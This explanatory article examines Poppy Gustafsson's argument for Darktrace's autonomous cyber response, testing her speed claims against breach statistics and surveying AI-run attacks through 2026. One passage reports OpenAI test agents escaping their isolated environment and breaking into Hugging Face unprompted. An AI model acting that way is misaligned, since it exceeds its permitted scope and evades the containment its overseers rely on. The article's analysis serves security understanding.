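# Poppy Gustafsson on letting AI respond to cyber attacks without a human

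## Gustafsson, Darktrace and how autonomous response works

Poppy Gustafsson is a British businesswoman who co-founded the cyber security company Darktrace in 2013 and helped lead it until September 2024. While there, she argued that organisations should let software contain a cyber attack without waiting for human approval, because human defenders react too slowly and attackers would soon be using AI too. She studied mathematics at Sheffield and, according to BusinessCloud, qualified as a chartered accountant in 2006. At Darktrace she was chief financial officer, then co-chief executive from 2016 and sole chief executive from 2020. She became the UK's investment minister in October 2024 and left the post in September 2025, during the reshuffle covered in City AM's *Poppy Gustafsson resigns as investment minister*. She is now a trustee of the defence think tank RUSI, according to RUSI's *Baroness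 Poppy Gustafsson CBE*. She made most of her case for autonomous response in interviews while selling a product that did what she recommended. Most of the public detail about how that product works also comes from Darktrace, which is an acceptable source for describing the mechanism but a much weaker one for claims about how well it performs.

### Detection, response and containment

Detection means noticing that an attack may be under way. Response is whatever the defenders then do about it, from cutting one network connection to wiping a laptop and restoring its files. Containment, the urgent part of response, means stopping the attack from spreading or doing more damage before anyone has fully investigated or removed it. Autonomous response is software that chooses and carries out an action against an attack in progress without first getting human approval. Darktrace originally called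 its product of this kind Antigena.

Darktrace first sold a system that detected attacks and alerted an organisation's security team, which then had to investigate and respond. In ChannelBuzz.ca's *Darktrace launches Antigena with autonomous defense against attacks* (2017), David Masson, then the company's country manager in Canada, presented Antigena as the step that "closes the loop". He said customers had kept asking whether Darktrace could fix the problem, and that it now could.

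That oversells it. Rik Turner, an analyst at the research firm Ovum, was more careful in the press release for the product's general launch, saying that customers could now contain attacks "until responders can root out their cause and eradicate them" (Darktrace, 2017). After Antigena acts, the malware may still be on the laptop, and somebody still has to find out how it got there.

### Learning what is normal

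Many older security tools look for threats that have already harmed someone. A researcher takes apart a piece of malware and records a signature, such as a distinctive string of code or the address of the server it connects to, and the tool then blocks whatever matches. Darktrace argues on its current network product page that at least one organisation has to fall victim to a new attack before anyone can formally identify it. This is correct, though it also serves Darktrace's interests. But a signature match usually identifies the attack, whereas an anomaly only shows that something is out of the ordinary.

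Anomaly detection software learns how an organisation normally behaves and treats departures from normal as possible attacks, whether or not they resemble known ones. Darktrace's software builds a picture of normal behaviour, which the company calls a "pattern of life", for every user and device. If a printer that has only ever exchanged data with the office's own computers starts sending files abroad one night, it stands out even if no security researcher has seen the malware responsible.

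*Darktrace, an immune system for computers*, a December 2019 article in the engineering magazine Ingenia, describes part of the method. The software's learning is unsupervised, meaning that nobody labels examples of good and bad traffic beforehand. It uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely an attack is and revises the estimate as evidence comes in. It then produces a percentage score for how likely the activity is to be a genuine threat. The engineers' difficulty was doing this in real time for up to 100 million packets a second (packets are the small units in which networks carry data).

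The revising matters because odd behaviour is common and attacks are rare. In an invented example, ten out of a million connections belong to an attack, and a certain oddity shows up in 90 percent of the attack connections and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Flagging every connection with that oddity picks out nine attack connections and about a thousand harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the software also requires a second, independent oddity with the same rates, about eight attack connections and one harmless one remain, and nearly nine alarms in ten are real. This is why the software has to combine weak signs instead of reacting to each. The improvement depends on the oddities being independent, but an employee who opens a laptop in a foreign hotel produces several at once, all with the same innocent cause.

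Other gaps remain however much computing power is available. If an attacker is already inside the network while the software is learning, it may learn to treat some of the attacker's activity as normal. Organisational changes, such as a merger, a new supplier or a move to different software, also look like departures from the past.

### From score to action

Antigena also uses the pattern of life to decide what a suspect device may keep doing. The software scores each departure from normal, and if the score crosses a threshold, Antigena picks an action in proportion to the threat. It then keeps monitoring. If the odd behaviour continues, the earlier episode counts towards the next score, and the next action is more restrictive.

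*The Future of AI-Powered Autonomous Response*, a 2018 Darktrace white paper, describes a hypothetical case. Malware on one device regularly contacts, or "beacons" to, an outside server in Portugal through which the attacker sends it commands. When the device's score rises just above the threshold, Antigena blocks only that connection.

When the malware switches to a fallback channel, Antigena restricts the device to its peer group's "pattern of life", meaning the connections and data transfers that it or similar devices typically make. If the threat grows further, Antigena restricts the device to its own normal behaviour until the security team has had time to investigate and clean up.

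Each stage restricts the device further. The first blocks a single connection, the second allows only what is normal for the device or any of its peers, and the last allows only what is normal for the device itself. The step from the first stage to the second is clever because the software no longer has to identify the bad connection. It blocks anything outside the group's pattern of life, including fallback channels the malware has not used yet.

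Darktrace adds that the device's user could keep using normal applications and file shares without noticing anything. This is plausible for someone whose work changes little from day to day, but someone who had to reach a new supplier's server that morning would notice fairly quickly. The method also does little against an attacker who can do damage through the device's usual connections, for instance by slowly copying files from a folder its owner opens every day.

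Darktrace is less clear about how much evidence Antigena needs before it acts. Elsewhere in the white paper, the company promises action only against "high-confidence" threats, but in the Portuguese example a "minimal" threshold is enough. The two are consistent if more severe actions require more evidence. Darktrace seems to mean this, though the white paper gives no formula linking score to action.

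A second case in the white paper, which Darktrace presents as real, shows the risk of waiting for a threshold before acting. An employee of a financial services firm opened a malicious file from her personal webmail on a company laptop. The laptop contacted an unusual outside domain and began downloading a program, which Darktrace's software marked as highly anomalous. Antigena acted only once the program had started encrypting files on shared drives, and then interrupted every attempt to write encrypted files there. Nobody from the security team was on site. Darktrace says the incident was over in seconds, which may well be true. But the download alone had not triggered an action, and an earlier block would have prevented the encryption.

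### The range of actions, and how they differ from a rule

One of Antigena's milder responses is to end a connection with a TCP reset, a standard network message that makes the computers at both ends drop the exchange. It can also reconfigure part of the network, change a user's permissions, freeze an account or shut out a device. In cloud services it can reset passwords or terminate a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). In online office applications it can end a user's open sessions or restrict the sharing of a file, and in email it can hold back or remove messages similar to one that has already infected somebody. Darktrace's current product page lists isolating infected devices, making a user log in again and blocking suspicious addresses. The company is more cautious around industrial machinery. Because safety is at stake, customers typically install Antigena at the border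 between the office network and the plant.

Some of these actions do much more harm than others when they are taken by mistake. Wrongly resetting a connection may only mean that someone has to reload a page. Wrongly freezing an account could disrupt payroll if it happens on the day the finance department runs it, and wrongly terminating a virtual machine could interrupt service to customers.

A conventional tool follows rules set in advance, such as blocking a file that matches a signature or quarantining a machine that looks infected. Darktrace argues that such rules can disconnect a machine over a minor match, yet miss malware that keeps changing its behaviour. Masson gave ChannelBuzz.ca an example from the testing in 2016, in which an insider was after an organisation's strategy documents on Brexit. He had opened files he would not normally open and was uploading a large amount of data.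 Antigena blocked that transfer and left his machine working. A quarantine rule might not have been triggered, and if it had, it would have cut him off entirely. A signature tool would probably have found nothing to match, because copying documents doesn't require malware.

Antigena does differ from rule-based tools, but Darktrace overstates the difference. In a later paper on Antigena, Darktrace (2022) denied that its AI works from a fixed list of responses written in advance. But people decided beforehand which kinds of action it could take. Customers decide whether the software acts at once within limits they have set (active mode) or waits for a person to approve each proposal (human confirmation mode). The 2018 white paper also describes settings that stop devices from using Google Drive or the anonymising network Tor, and those are ordinary rules. The response can also be blunt. In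 one of the successes described in the 2017 launch announcement, Antigena isolated an infected device at a healthcare organisation hit by ransomware, just as a quarantine rule would have done. The software works out afresh each time only how unusual the behaviour is for that device and what the device would be doing if nothing were wrong.

### Launch dates and later names

Accounts differ on when Antigena launched, mostly because its general release came more than a year after its announcement. Darktrace (2016) announced it on 1 March 2016, with separate modules for internet access, for email and chat, and for network connections and permissions. About 20 customers received it that year in a limited release. It became generally available on 5 April 2017, a day after Wired reported that Darktrace's AI was now responding to hacks automatically. The timeline in Technology Magazine's *How Darktrace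 is Approaching Cybersecurity in the Age of AI* gives 2016 as the launch year, as does Ingenia. By June 2017, Darktrace (2017) was already describing the product as "autonomous response technology".

Darktrace then expanded the product beyond the office network. Darktrace (2018) announced a second version that September. In 2019 the company added modules for cloud services, email and online applications, and in January 2022 it extended the technology to endpoints, meaning laptops and similar devices, wherever their owners take them.

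Darktrace was still using the name Antigena in March 2022, when AI News (2022) covered an update to the product. It then split its range into products with names in capitals. By the time it launched PREVENT, which finds weaknesses before an attack, its detection product was called DETECT and its autonomous response product RESPOND, according to Data Centre Solutions. In April 2024 it brought all its products together as the ActiveAI Security Platform (Darktrace, 2024). That August it merged DETECT and RESPOND (Darktrace, *Introducing ‘Defend Beyond’*, 2024) and began selling them together under names based on what they protect, such as Darktrace / NETWORK and Darktrace / EMAIL, so autonomous response no longer had its own brand. Since August 2026 the platform has been called the Behavioral Defense Platform, and it also monitors the behaviour of customers' AI agents. Darktrace (2026) promises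 that it will respond "without waiting on a human when immediate action is required".

Darktrace's software still uses the name Antigena. In an April 2025 blog post, Darktrace analysts listed response models with names such as "Antigena Network Scan Block" and "Antigena Large Data Volume Outbound Block". These names read like a trigger with an action attached, which is another reason not to take the talk of having no rules literally. The post describes four ransomware incidents at Darktrace customers in autumn 2024. The software detected the intruders and suggested ways to contain them, but autonomous response was not switched on. The attackers encrypted files in three of the four incidents.

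## Her argument that human defenders are too slow

Gustafsson usually gave several reasons at once for letting software act without a person: attacks are fast, staff go home, the next attack will differ from the last, and an alarm alone does not stop an attack. These reasons are separate, and someone could accept two of them and still want a person to approve every action.

### Her four claims

"Attacks are already outpacing humans' ability to combat them," she said in *Poppy Gustafsson*, a TechHQ interview from about 2019. She gave no timings. Her evidence was malware that changed its behaviour to stay hidden, and the prospect of criminals using AI to launch attacks en masse. Neither is strictly about reaction time. Attackers can outpace defenders by moving through a network before anyone responds, but also by launching more attacks than a security team can investigate, or by inventing methods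 faster than it can learn them. In May 2021 she told TIME that criminals were exploiting a staffing problem, the fact that "humans are underresourced". Her successor, Jill Popelka, pointed to gaps in knowledge in PwC's *As organisations transform, it's crucial to anticipate potential security blind spots*, saying that human defenders "can't keep up with the pace of change" and so always have a blind spot. Darktrace did give a time in a marketing piece, *The age of algorithms*, which says that malicious code can encrypt or steal data "in under a minute".

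"Unlike humans, AI is always on," Gustafsson told TechHQ, so customers could rely on Antigena late at night, at weekends or while somebody took a break.

Gustafsson told TIME that the next threat is "unimaginable", so Darktrace spent no time studying threats and studied the customer's business instead. In early 2024, she said in Masters of Scale's *Battling cyber attacks and deepfakes with AI* that "novel threats are the new normal" and that the "vast majority" of attacks were novel and unpredictable. She added that companies still need firewalls and antivirus software against the attacks they already know about.

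In the same podcast, she divided Darktrace's history into three phases to explain why an alarm is not enough. In the reactive phase, the software spotted an attack and rang an alarm. The company was pleased with this at first, she said, but soon realised that it couldn't "simply be another alarm bell ringing". In the active phase, the software also began to stop attacks. A customer "might have lost a few files", she said, but would not lose a great deal of data. In the proactive phase, the software uses what it has learned about an organisation to find weak points before an attacker does. Some weak points matter little, like a window left ajar that leads only to the stationery room, but an unbolted door to the crown jewels needs attention at once.

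### What each claim supports

Defenders need another way to spot attacks that match no known signature, and anomaly detection is a reasonable candidate. But the novelty of an attack doesn't justify letting software respond without human approval. In Antigena's human confirmation mode, the software can detect a new kind of attack and still wait for a person to approve its proposed action. Novelty may even be a mild reason to keep that person, since an unfamiliar attack is hard to tell apart from an unfamiliar but harmless event.

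Gustafsson's claim about alarms supports having some response, but she goes straight from an alarm to software that changes the network by itself. She skips the obvious option in between, where a member of the security team hears the alarm and presses a button. To rule that out, she has to show that the person would be too slow or absent.

The absence of staff is a reason to let the AI act without approval, but only during the hours when nobody is watching. In The Next Web's *Darktrace’s co-CEO on trusting AI to fight cyberattacks on our behalf* (2020), Gustafsson said that some early customers at first switched the AI on only when they were out of the office. An organisation can also pay for night cover. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes more than four full-time staff on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. A bank can afford that, but the small hospice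 that Gustafsson mentioned to Masters of Scale as a favourite customer probably can't. The hospice could hire an outside monitoring service instead. Sophos (2026), a British security company that sells such a service, recommends this.

Of Gustafsson's claims, only her claim that human defenders are too slow would justify autonomous response even when the whole security team is at work.

### Where the time goes

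The time it takes to contain an attack has three parts:

time to containment = detection + decision + action

Detection lasts from the start of the attack until a person or a tool notices it. The decision is working out whether the alarm is real and what to do about it. The action is the block itself. Autonomous response mainly shortens the decision. It may also shorten the action a little, but a security team with ordinary tools can already isolate a laptop in a few clicks.

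Suppose ransomware encrypts 100 files a second and security software detects it immediately. The ransomware encrypts 120,000 files if a person takes 20 minutes to decide how to respond, and 200 if software decides in 2 seconds. But if an intruder goes undetected for ten days, or 14,400 minutes, cutting the decision from 20 minutes to 2 seconds shortens the time from intrusion to decision by about 0.14 percent.

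The percentage is a fair measure only if the intruder does harm at a steady rate, and many don't. An intruder may look around quietly for ten days and do all the damage in the last hour. If the alarm goes off as the encryption starts, the ten quiet days hardly matter, and a faster decision would again save 120,000 files. If it goes off after the intruder has copied the data out of the network, even an immediate decision is too late to prevent the theft. So the case for speed depends on how soon attackers do damage after getting in, and on whether defenders notice them before the damage is done.

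Darktrace conflated these problems. Just before its "under a minute" claim, it cited a Ponemon Institute finding that American companies take 206 days on average to identify a breach. That is a good reason to improve detection but no reason to skip approval, because 20 minutes is less than 0.01% of 206 days.

### How fast attackers move once inside

The measurement most favourable to Gustafsson comes from CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company. It measured "breakout time", the period between an attacker's first access and their movement onto another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began taking data within four minutes of getting in. The figures are based on what CrowdStrike's threat hunters and analysts observed while tracking more than 280 named groups, but its announcement gives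 neither the number of intrusions nor the spread around the average.

After breakout, isolating one machine may no longer be enough, although breakout itself is not yet damage. A 20-minute decision takes up more than two-thirds of a 29-minute window, not counting the time for detection and action. The wait for approval can therefore decide the outcome against an average attacker of this kind, and any human process is too slow to stop the one who broke out in 27 seconds.

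CrowdStrike's next report covers the year to June 2026 and includes a case in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains that this edition counts automated attacks, while earlier ones counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, so their totals are not directly comparable. CrowdStrike (2026) also found that, for software flaws with published working attack code, 88 percent of the exploitation it saw in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's publication. That is alarming for anyone who installs security updates once a month, but approving containment faster would not change how quickly attackers get in.

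Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reported that in breaches investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, the median time for one criminal group to hand a compromised network to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This figure measures how quickly access changes hands, not how fast an attack spreads. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) explains that the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware during the first infection, so the partner has access almost at once and can use it whenever it likes. Hand-offs occurred in only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In one of them, roughly 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. A security team that was on duty and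 took the first alert seriously could have responded in that time.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) explains its method more fully. Its analysts sorted details of 661 cases that the company's response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025 into 52 fields, and set aside cases they could not clarify. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees supplied 84 percent of the data. Attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Windows system that controls accounts and permissions across a network. That is far longer than CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, but the two companies measured different steps in different groups of victims.

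Time to encryption is harder to determine. Darktrace's "under a minute" is how quickly malicious code can encrypt data once it is running, and excludes the time the attacker spent getting it there.

### How long attackers go unnoticed

Sophos found that attackers typically stole data about 79 hours after the attack began and 1.9 hours before anyone detected them. Earlier detection might have saved that data, but deciding faster how to respond would not have, because the theft came before anyone knew of the attack.

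The median time before detection in the Sophos cases was three days. It was two days for customers whose networks Sophos staff already monitored, and five for those who called in its incident response team. This is modest evidence for human monitoring as an alternative to autonomous response, although customers who pay for monitoring may also be better protected in other ways. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours, the median was 14 days. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean workers who had taken remote jobs under false identities. Responding 20 minutes sooner makes little difference when a spy has already been reading email for four months.

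In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, however, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker, presumably through a ransom demand. The victim found it first in only 41 percent. Deciding faster how to respond cannot help an organisation that has received no alert.

All these samples are biased towards serious incidents, because organisations call in responders when something has gone badly wrong. An attack that a security team or software stopped in its first minute may never reach the data, so the figures describe failures well but can't show how often a faster decision prevented one. SANS, a security training organisation, also cautions that each company's statistics reflect its own view of the problem.

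### Nights, weekends and new attacks

Her claim about defenders' absence is better supported. Sophos found that attackers deployed 88 percent of ransomware outside the victim's local working hours, which it takes to be 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday. About 70 percent of the week falls outside those hours, so attacks timed at random would produce a figure of about 70 percent. At 88 percent, attackers deployed ransomware about three times as often per hour outside working hours as during them. For data theft the share was 79 percent, or about one and a half times the working-hours rate. In a separate set of 321 cases going back to January 2023, 37 percent of attacks with a known starting time began between 11pm and 3am, more than twice the share expected by chance.

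The Sophos cases count against her claim that most attacks are novel. The attackers used the same tools and techniques they had used for years. Two-thirds of the cases began with a weakness in identity, such as a stolen or guessed password. In the 52 cases where investigators could confirm which software flaw the attacker had used, the maker had published a fix or warning a median of 322 days earlier. Her claim gets more support from Mandiant, which estimates that attackers now begin exploiting a new flaw, on average, seven days before a fix exists. But an attacker who exploits a new flaw may use only familiar techniques afterwards.

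Anomaly detection is still useful against old methods. An intruder with a stolen password leaves no malware signature, and every login looks valid. Gustafsson made a good comparison in TIME to a thief with your car keys, who sets off no alarm but moves the seat, changes the radio station and drives at a different speed. Kutscher recommends behaviour-based detection partly because attackers keep changing their infrastructure and use custom malware. This is a better argument for Darktrace's method than the claim that most attacks are unprecedented, but anomaly detection doesn't require the software to act without approval.

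### The GCHQ warning and the MalwareTech objection

By 2026 British officials were using the phrase "machine speed". In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister contrasted "a machine-speed threat" with "human-speed bureaucracy". On 27 May, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence and cyber security agency GCHQ, gave its first annual lecture at Bletchley Park, published in full in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). She urged businesses to act immediately and said GCHQ had drawn up a blueprint for building agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, into "machine speed cyber defence".

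Her lecture is good evidence of how urgent GCHQ considers the problem, but not of how fast attacks are, because she gave no measurement. It also doesn't clearly endorse autonomous response. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*, the planned system would use AI agents to detect and flag threats to critical infrastructure, airlines and telecoms firms, and should be working within five years. Darktrace flagged threats in its reactive phase. Patricia Titus of the security company Abnormal AI, who was welcoming the lecture, supplied the line in the article that sounds most like Gustafsson: "You cannot fight machine-speed attacks with human-speed defenses".

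Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* that "machine speed" describes only a small subset of attacks. He says attacks that spread by themselves are old, and that in 2003 the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. Espionage and targeted ransomware usually do organisations the most harm, and in those attacks human attackers still do most of the work between the first foothold and control of the network. He accepts that attackers are getting faster, but points out that the breakout times CrowdStrike reports were already falling before ChatGPT.

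Hutchins bases "small subset" on more than a decade of studying criminals' systems from the inside, but he gives no count of attacks by type, so the phrase is an informed judgement. His argument also doesn't refute all of Gustafsson's case, since a human attacker who needs 29 minutes can still beat a security team that needs an hour.

His more damaging point is that acting on an alert can take too long, however quickly software assesses it. In many organisations an alert goes to an analyst, becomes an incident and goes to other departments for review before anyone acts, which can take days. All of this has to happen within the 29 minutes. If the action takes 30 minutes, he writes, an average attacker wins even if the software assesses the alert in milliseconds. He is criticising products that use generative AI to sort alerts and leave the rest to people. The criticism is weaker for Antigena,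 which carries out the block itself.

Hutchins also agrees with Gustafsson that software should act without human approval, at least for some alerts. When a tool catches someone extracting stored passwords from a computer's memory, he wants it to isolate the machine and lock the account at once, because "you can't un-ransom a network". Standard security tools can already do this with a fixed rule, and he sees no need for AI. He would rather prevent the theft by keeping passwords out of reach and stopping office computers from connecting directly to one another. A fixed rule works here because almost nobody extracts passwords from memory by accident, but it works much less well against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

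## Machines fighting machines and the forecast of AI attackers

Gustafsson told TechHQ in about 2019 that once attackers had AI, it would be "almost impossible for human defenders to keep up", so defenders would need AI of their own.

Gustafsson told TechHQ that breaking into a business used to be slow manual work, but AI let criminals do it en masse "at the click of a button". She expected full-blown AI-powered malware before long, and with it "a true cyber arms race". In March 2020 she told The Next Web that "we can't bring humans to a machine fight". If attackers moved quickly to AI, she said, there would be "a war of algorithms", with Darktrace on the front line. In April 2021, with Darktrace about to list on the London stock market, she told Sweney and Hern (2021) of the Guardian to expect "little pieces of code fighting in the background of our businesses", not Terminator-style robots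 shooting each other.

Her colleagues used similar language. Nicole Eagan, who led Darktrace alongside her, predicted "a full-on war of algorithms" in *Darktrace CEO* (Hackett, 2019), a year before Gustafsson used the phrase. Around 2016, an unnamed Darktrace interviewee told Information Age that security was becoming "an arms race of machines against machines".

They were less consistent about whether the race had started. The Information Age interviewee said it had, and described an attack Darktrace had caught at a client in India that used AI to learn how the network's users behaved and blend in with them, but didn't explain how Darktrace knew that AI was involved. In 2020 The Next Web wrote of "clear evidence" that hackers were using AI, but those are the reporter's words, and Gustafsson's own quote begins with "if". In 2021 she told Sweney and Hern that she didn't think it would be "very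 long" until attackers had AI. This contradicts the claim that Darktrace had caught an AI attacker in 2016, unless its executives meant different things by "AI".

### Three meanings of a machine fight

They may well have done, because a "machine fight" can mean at least three things.

The oldest is ordinary self-spreading malware, such as the SQL Slammer worm. It follows fixed instructions, uses no AI, and can infect only computers that have the flaw it exploits.

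AI can also help human attackers, for instance by writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving away a password or opening a malicious file. The attacker gets more done, but each attack still has to wait for a person to pick the victim and decide what to do next.

In an AI-run attack, an AI system chooses and carries out many of the steps itself. People may have built the system and chosen its target, but when a login fails, it selects the next step without their input.

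Gustafsson moved between these meanings. Programmers can write the adaptive malware she mentioned to TechHQ without any AI. Her forecast of attacks en masse at the click of a button and the "war of algorithms" are closest to AI-run attacks. "Little pieces of code fighting" would also describe Slammer and a firewall, although she was talking about highly targeted attacks that people might not be able to spot. By early 2024 she had a concrete example of the middle kind. She told Masters of Scale that attackers were using generative AI to write more fluent phishing emails, sometimes in a language that wasn't their own. Dave Palmer, Darktrace's director of technology, had warned a House of Lords committee in 2018 that attackers could use AI to imitate people's writing styles, according to Hackett.

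Her argument has much force only when AI runs the attack itself. Better phishing emails are a reason to make stolen passwords less useful, but they don't speed up the attacker who reads the replies.

### What attackers had done with AI by late 2026

In November 2025, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, described how attackers had moved within the previous year from using AI to save effort to deploying AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google added in a summary that some of this malware could write malicious scripts and change its own code to evade detection. This is fairly close to the AI-powered malware Gustafsson had forecast about six years earlier. Attackers more commonly used AI in modest ways. The February edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that in the last quarter of 2025, AI was making attackers more productive at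 researching victims, deceiving people and developing malware.

As late as 28 April 2026, Google's Sandra Joyce said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely seen (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. (A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) The people behind it planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented that.

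The case with the clearest timing comes from Google's September report. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes how an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents with written instructions. The agents scanned for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and took thousands of them in under six hours, fixing technical problems without an operator. A person broke in and prepared the attack, and AI did most of what followed. A security team on duty could have cut the theft short if it had noticed, but the theft would have been hard to spot because the traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate.

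In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards switched off, when they got out of their isolated test environment. The agents found their own way to Hugging Face and, according to OpenAI, were trying to solve the test. The incident is strong evidence that AI can run an attack, but weaker evidence about what criminals could do that summer, because OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model that it used only internally.

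Four months later, criminals, or possibly spies, were using AI to carry out attacks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaw each update fixed, wrote an exploit and used it. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from end to end. The victim data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. "Without a human in the loop" describes only the intrusions, since somebody built the system and its configuration file had instructions for the user on where to enter the keys for the AI services. Otto doesn't say how long a single intrusion took.

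Google has a commercial interest here, as Darktrace did. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published the same day, offers the company's own AI product as the defence against autonomous attacks. Government agencies have less commercial interest, and by late November three of them were reporting something similar. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced its first cases on 24 November in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, said there had been five, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency described the attacks as carried out "with the assistance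 of an AI agent", which does not specify how much people did.

The four-out-of-five figure is a poor guide to how often such attacks work. Organisations came forward voluntarily, and one that had fended off an AI agent might not have known it, let alone told the government.

Italy's incident response team has directly observed AI agents breaking into a large number of systems within a few hours. The agents worked in parallel without human input and adapted within seconds. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Some took internet-facing services offline, and others gave attackers a foothold for further work by agents.

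Gustafsson was right that AI would come to run attacks, but she expected it too soon. "It won't be long" is hard to prove wrong because it gives no year, but she said much the same in 2019 and 2021, and Google didn't report an attack run entirely by AI until November 2026. A customer who bought Antigena in 2019 because they expected AI-run attacks soon would have spent years using it against human attackers.

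### Whether AI attacks require AI defence

Gustafsson told TechHQ that organisations would have to trust new technology "to take control" because attacks were becoming "too clever and stealthy to combat other than with other AIs". She infers that AI attackers make AI defenders necessary, and then that those defenders must act without human approval. Neither step follows automatically, so her conclusion still needs further argument.

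Patching a flaw closes it to AI agents and human attackers alike. The Swiss cyber chief said in Constantin (2026), *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, and his agency wants organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours. The weaknesses that British officials saw agents exploiting were old ones: passwords left in shared code, badly configured systems, and services with a default login or none at all. They thought the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. A company can fix a default login months before an attack, and the fix then works without anyone having to react.

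Limits on access work in a similar way. If an account can open only one folder, an agent that steals its password can open only that folder, however quickly it moves and even if its method of attack is new.

Patching does have a serious gap, and AI is widening it. The system Otto describes starts from the patch, so publishing a fix also gives attackers a head start against everyone who hasn't installed it. A zero-day has no patch to install. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count covers every kind of attacker, so AI may explain only part of the rise.

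Cheap attacks also make every remaining weakness more dangerous, because attackers can try more often. In a hypothetical example where each attempt on a company has a one in a thousand chance of success, a hundred attempts give about a 10 percent chance of at least one break-in, and a thousand give 63 percent. If better basic security cuts the chance per attempt to one in ten thousand, the risk from a thousand attempts drops to about 10 percent. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, because trying a patched flaw a thousand times works no better than trying it once. Still, an organisation that faces many more attempts should expect some to succeed, and it needs a way to contain them.

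That containment might use AI and still leave the decisions to people. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains that the company used an openly available AI model to investigate the July break-in. This was AI defence against an AI attacker, but the investigation did not require software to block anything without human approval.

The Italian evidence is the best reason to go further. Suppose a person takes five minutes to approve each block, and the agent takes ten seconds to find another route. The agent is then free to work about 97 percent of the time. Isolating the whole machine requires only one approval, but it also stops whoever was using it. Antigena's milder actions, such as cutting a single connection, may need repeating every time the attacker changes method, so they depend on acting without approval far more than a quarantine does. Gustafsson's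 case would have been stronger if she had made this point, which is about how quickly an attacker adapts and holds even if the defending software isn't especially clever.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at GTIG, expects the problem to get worse. He told ITPro that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". The unnamed Darktrace interviewee of 2016 described a more modest approach than a war of algorithms, in which customers used AI to slow an attack down, "giving humans time to catch up and make decisions". Software still acts first under this approach, but only as a temporary measure, and the evidence of 2026 supports this better than it supports removing people from the response.

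### Basic security and home advantage

Gustafsson told TechHQ that patching and firewalls were important, but she doubted that they could deal with unfamiliar attacks or with threats that had already got in. In 2024 she told Masters of Scale that she agreed with secure design, which means building security into products from the start, and that making the attacker's job harder was the "first port of call". But she thought the approach relied on attacks being predictable, and said it could never remove all risk.

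She is right about the risk but only partly right about the reason. Some secure design does rely on knowing the attack, but limiting what each account can reach doesn't. She gave a better reason in the same interview: "something's always forgotten or missed", or the person whose job was to lock the doors had an off day. The British list of old weaknesses is more or less a list of such lapses, so it supports having a second line of defence even if attacks aren't novel.

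Her most optimistic claim was that defenders have "the home turf advantage". They know their business, its culture and its digital identity better than anyone else, she said, and AI could use that knowledge to keep them ahead of the attacker. Anomaly detection applies this idea. An AI agent that has just broken in has no information about which servers the payroll department normally uses, and its search for them may expose it. According to Otto, Google found that the new attack tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces.

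Less reassuringly, the Italian team found that each of an agent's actions looks like normal traffic when taken alone, so defenders have to consider where requests come from, how often they arrive, how much data moves and in what order things happen. The two findings are compatible, since many ordinary-looking requests can be noisy as a whole, and both favour software that models what is usual for the organisation. That advantage would shrink if attackers' agents first learned the network's usual patterns, which is what Darktrace said it had seen in India in 2016.

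It is also smaller than it sounds in organisations that don't know their own systems well. When an agent gets in with a password that an employee left in shared code years ago, the attacker has found something the organisation had forgotten.

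## How she asked customers to trust AI that acts alone

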